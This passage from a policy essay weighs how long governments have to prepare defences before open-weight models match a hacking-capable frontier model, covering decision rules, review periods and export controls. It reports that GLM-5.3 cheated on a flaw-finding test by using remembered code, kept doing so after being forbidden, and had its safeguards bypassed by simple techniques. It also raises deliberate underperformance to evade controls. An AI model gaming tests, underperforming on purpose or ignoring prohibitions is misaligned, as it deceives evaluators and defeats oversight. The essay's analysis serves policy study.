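The time left to prepare defences is the time open-weight models take to match a new frontier model, minus the time the government takes to respond. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the White House completed its framework around 1 August. Under CAISI's May estimate that open-weight models trail by eight months, an equivalent would arrive around 7 December, leaving about 128 days. Its July estimate of six months moves the date to around 7 October and leaves about 67 days.

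Both estimates describe general ability, but the concern about Mythos Preview was hacking. CAISI estimated GLM-5.2's lag in cyber ability at only four months. With that lag, an equivalent to Mythos Preview would have arrived on 7 August, leaving the government less than a week.

The open-weight models released since April show which estimate was closest. Kimi K3 came first, with weights due by 27 July, before the framework was complete. It finished The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts, whereas Mythos Preview had finished it in three in April. Kimi K3 also got less far on average, so it had not yet matched Mythos Preview.

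GLM-5.3 is a better candidate. The Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) unveiled it in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it directly with Mythos Preview because both can build complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other evidence roughly agrees. Barry's gap of six to seven months points to closed models from about February if counted back from the release of the weights, or from March or April if counted back from the October estimate.

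By 4 November, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* had reproduced Moonshot's own results on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 83.0. CAISI had earlier measured 57.2 for Mythos Preview. Its set-up was different, so small differences from Moonshot's scores are meaningless, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead of more than 17 points over Mythos Preview is harder to dismiss.

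The government therefore had between four weeks and three months after completing the framework. CAISI's general estimates of the gap had implied two to four months, which was somewhat too long.

Some defenders did not have to wait for the framework. Anthropic's partners started looking for vulnerabilities in critical software in April, almost five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, and found more than 10,000 by Fasano and colleagues' count. Organisations without access to Mythos Preview had to rely on others to repair the software they used, and were not protected until the repairs were installed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 attacked six recent versions of the Firefox browser by working backwards from repairs that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. Delivering updates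 faster would have given defenders more time without any government decision.

### Acting early or waiting for a better test

Waiting for firm evidence uses up the time left for defence, while acting on weak evidence may burden everyone for nothing. As with a company's safeguards, acting pays, on average, when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is now the probability of the harm if the government does nothing, *L* the loss avoided and *C* the cost of acting. No test supplies *p* directly, but officials can turn the rule round and ask how high *p* would have to be. If the loss is five times the cost, acting pays once *p* is above 20%.

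The rule does not cover whether to wait for a better test. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new closed model gives attackers a serious new ability. Restricting the model would avoid a loss of 100 if the suspicion is right, but would lose 20 in use either way. The restriction is useful for only 120 days, because an open-weight equivalent will then appear. Both the benefit and the lost use build up evenly over that time. Restricting the model at once has an expected gain of 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10.

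A better test would catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. If it gave its result instantly, the regulator could restrict the model only if the test flagged it, and the expected gain would be

0.3 × 0.8 × (100 − 20) − 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 = 17.8

Each day of waiting loses 1/120 of that gain.

| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Never restrict the model | 0 |
| Restrict it at once for 120 days | 10 |
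| Wait for a three-week test | 14.7 |
| Wait for an eight-week test | 9.5 |
| Restrict it at once, and lift the restriction if a three-week test does not flag it | 16.4 |

With these numbers, waiting for a test is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 53 days, which rules out the eight-week test but not the three-week one. The best choice is to restrict the model while the three-week test runs, because so short a restriction does little harm if the suspicion proves wrong.

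If the suspicion is weaker, at 10%, *p* × *L* is 10, which is less than the cost of 20, so the regulator should instead leave the model available until the result arrives. The regulator can use the simple rule to decide what to do during the test, but should decide whether to run the test based on its quality and speed.

The calculation assumes that the regulator can lift the restriction promptly. If officials tend to leave temporary measures in place, the calculation overstates the benefit of restricting early. It also assumes that the regulator can still act after waiting, which is untrue of open weights because nobody can recall them once they are published. A short hold before publication is therefore more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Z.ai used its two-week hold on GLM-5.3 for safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity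 Gains*.

### Ways to gain time

A government that chooses its response beforehand can save most of the time it would otherwise spend deciding. It could announce, for instance, that if any open-weight model finishes The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts, it will warn the operators of critical infrastructure within a week and pay for urgent repairs. Kimi K3 would have triggered that response on 23 July. The threshold has to specify the test, the computing allowance, who runs the test and what follows, or officials will argue about these when a result arrives. Order 14409 does part of this for closed models, though its threshold is secret.

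Forecasts let a government act before there are any test results, but they have a poor record on timing, as the virology test showed. UK AISI warned in July that its measured gap did not predict whether open-weight developers would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview. Two months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that Z.ai had largely repeated it. Forecasts are a reasonable basis for repairing software or stockpiling vaccines, which are useful even if the forecast is wrong by a year, but a poor basis for taking a product away from its users.

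A longer review before release gives testers more time. An eight-week laboratory trial would have fit within the 90 days in the May draft of the executive order, but it does not fit within the 30 days in the signed order. However, the review comes before a developer releases the model to trusted partners, so a longer one would also delay defenders' access. Competition also limits how long a review can usefully last. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, and 60 more days of review would have moved its release to 31 October, four days before anyone could download a model with the same general score. The delay might also have slowed Moonshot if the company learns from the answers of released American models, as several Chinese developers reportedly do, though some of them deny it.

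*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law on frontier developers, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable model to help build later frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The proposal is mainly about keeping people in control of AI development, but it would also help weapons testers, because they could finish testing one model before the company used it to speed up work on the next.

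As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of models once AI starts building its own successors. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days in total, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can check any of this, since Anthropic sets the dates and decides what counts as safety work. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei also wants the law to require, could check it if companies gave them enough access.

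Tests during training could provide results before a model is finished. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants companies to assess risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally. But early tests can miss abilities that appear late in training. According to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, while GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 in Moonshot's. Even allowing for the different set-ups, a test of the base model would have given little warning. Developers would have to repeat the tests after each major stage of training.

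### Export controls set by benchmark results

Export rules have mostly relied on computing power, which officials can measure more easily than danger. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that this measure misses much of what matters in war. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. A Chinese dataset was designed to train software to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Both applications need far less computing power than the rules treat as dangerous.

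Gupta and Reddie propose regularly updated benchmarks of abilities relevant to weapons, which officials would use to revise the thresholds for export controls and disclosure. For example, if anyone can download a model that scores 75 on a test of attack skills, requiring a licence for American models that score 60 protects very little. The government could raise the threshold as open-weight models improve, and would have a published reason for doing so.

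Basing controls on test results would work better for models than for chips. A decision on new chips depends on what the buyer will train next, but tests of its current models only show what it did with the chips it already has. Developers could also game a benchmark by training on its questions to look strong, or by making a model underperform to avoid controls. Officials would need private tests, and would still have to test specialised military systems separately from chatbots.

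Chip controls may also gain time by slowing rivals. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that tighter rules on renting computing power had allegedly made Zhipu postpone releases. The article suggests that these rules, together with stronger defences against copying, could widen the gap to nine months, from three to six. That estimate is uncertain, as the 64-day gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro shows.

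### False alarms, revised thresholds and rivals

An automatic threshold can produce many false alarms, even if the test is fairly good. Suppose that ten of 200 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. It flags nine dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms are false. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to a warning or a second test, but not if it leads directly to a ban.

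Models can also score well on real tests by remembering answers. The security company Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Its score therefore partly reflected familiarity with the software. In separate tests, the model kept using remembered code after Irregular had forbidden it. Memory does not explain all of the model's results, since it also completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, the company's best result for an open-weight model.

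Governments and companies can revise a threshold once it becomes inconvenient. Gupta and Reddie think this is especially easy if nobody has defined the harm the threshold is supposed to prevent. The Commerce Department issued its rule on chips and model weights in January 2025 and announced its withdrawal four months later, mainly citing burdens on industry and diplomacy. No new measurement of danger prompted the change. According to National Law Review, the department sent a draft replacement for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. In July the department was still promising to act.

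Legal requirements for risk reports can also become a formality. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports them but fears that companies would write one document for the law and use another in practice. A government could make it harder to change thresholds quietly by publishing each one and requiring written reasons for any change before the next model is tested.

American rules do not bind Chinese developers. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Chinese companies have shown some restraint, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is still very capable. The company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training, which lowered its score on an internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

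Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small requires many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants an early pause and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. A smaller step would help with the narrower problem of the delay between test results and decisions. The American and Chinese governments could quickly tell each other about dangerous findings. Amodei mentions that the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline could also carry test results if both governments agreed.

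None of these measures helps much when a government has the evidence but does not want to act on it. Nixon's officials had advice that they could monitor a ban on MIRV tests, but they valued the American lead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-moving tree creature. Yet the Commerce Department took only three days to act in June 2026, when senior officials wanted to. It had far less public evidence than CAISI later published about GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and neither assessment led to any announced decision.
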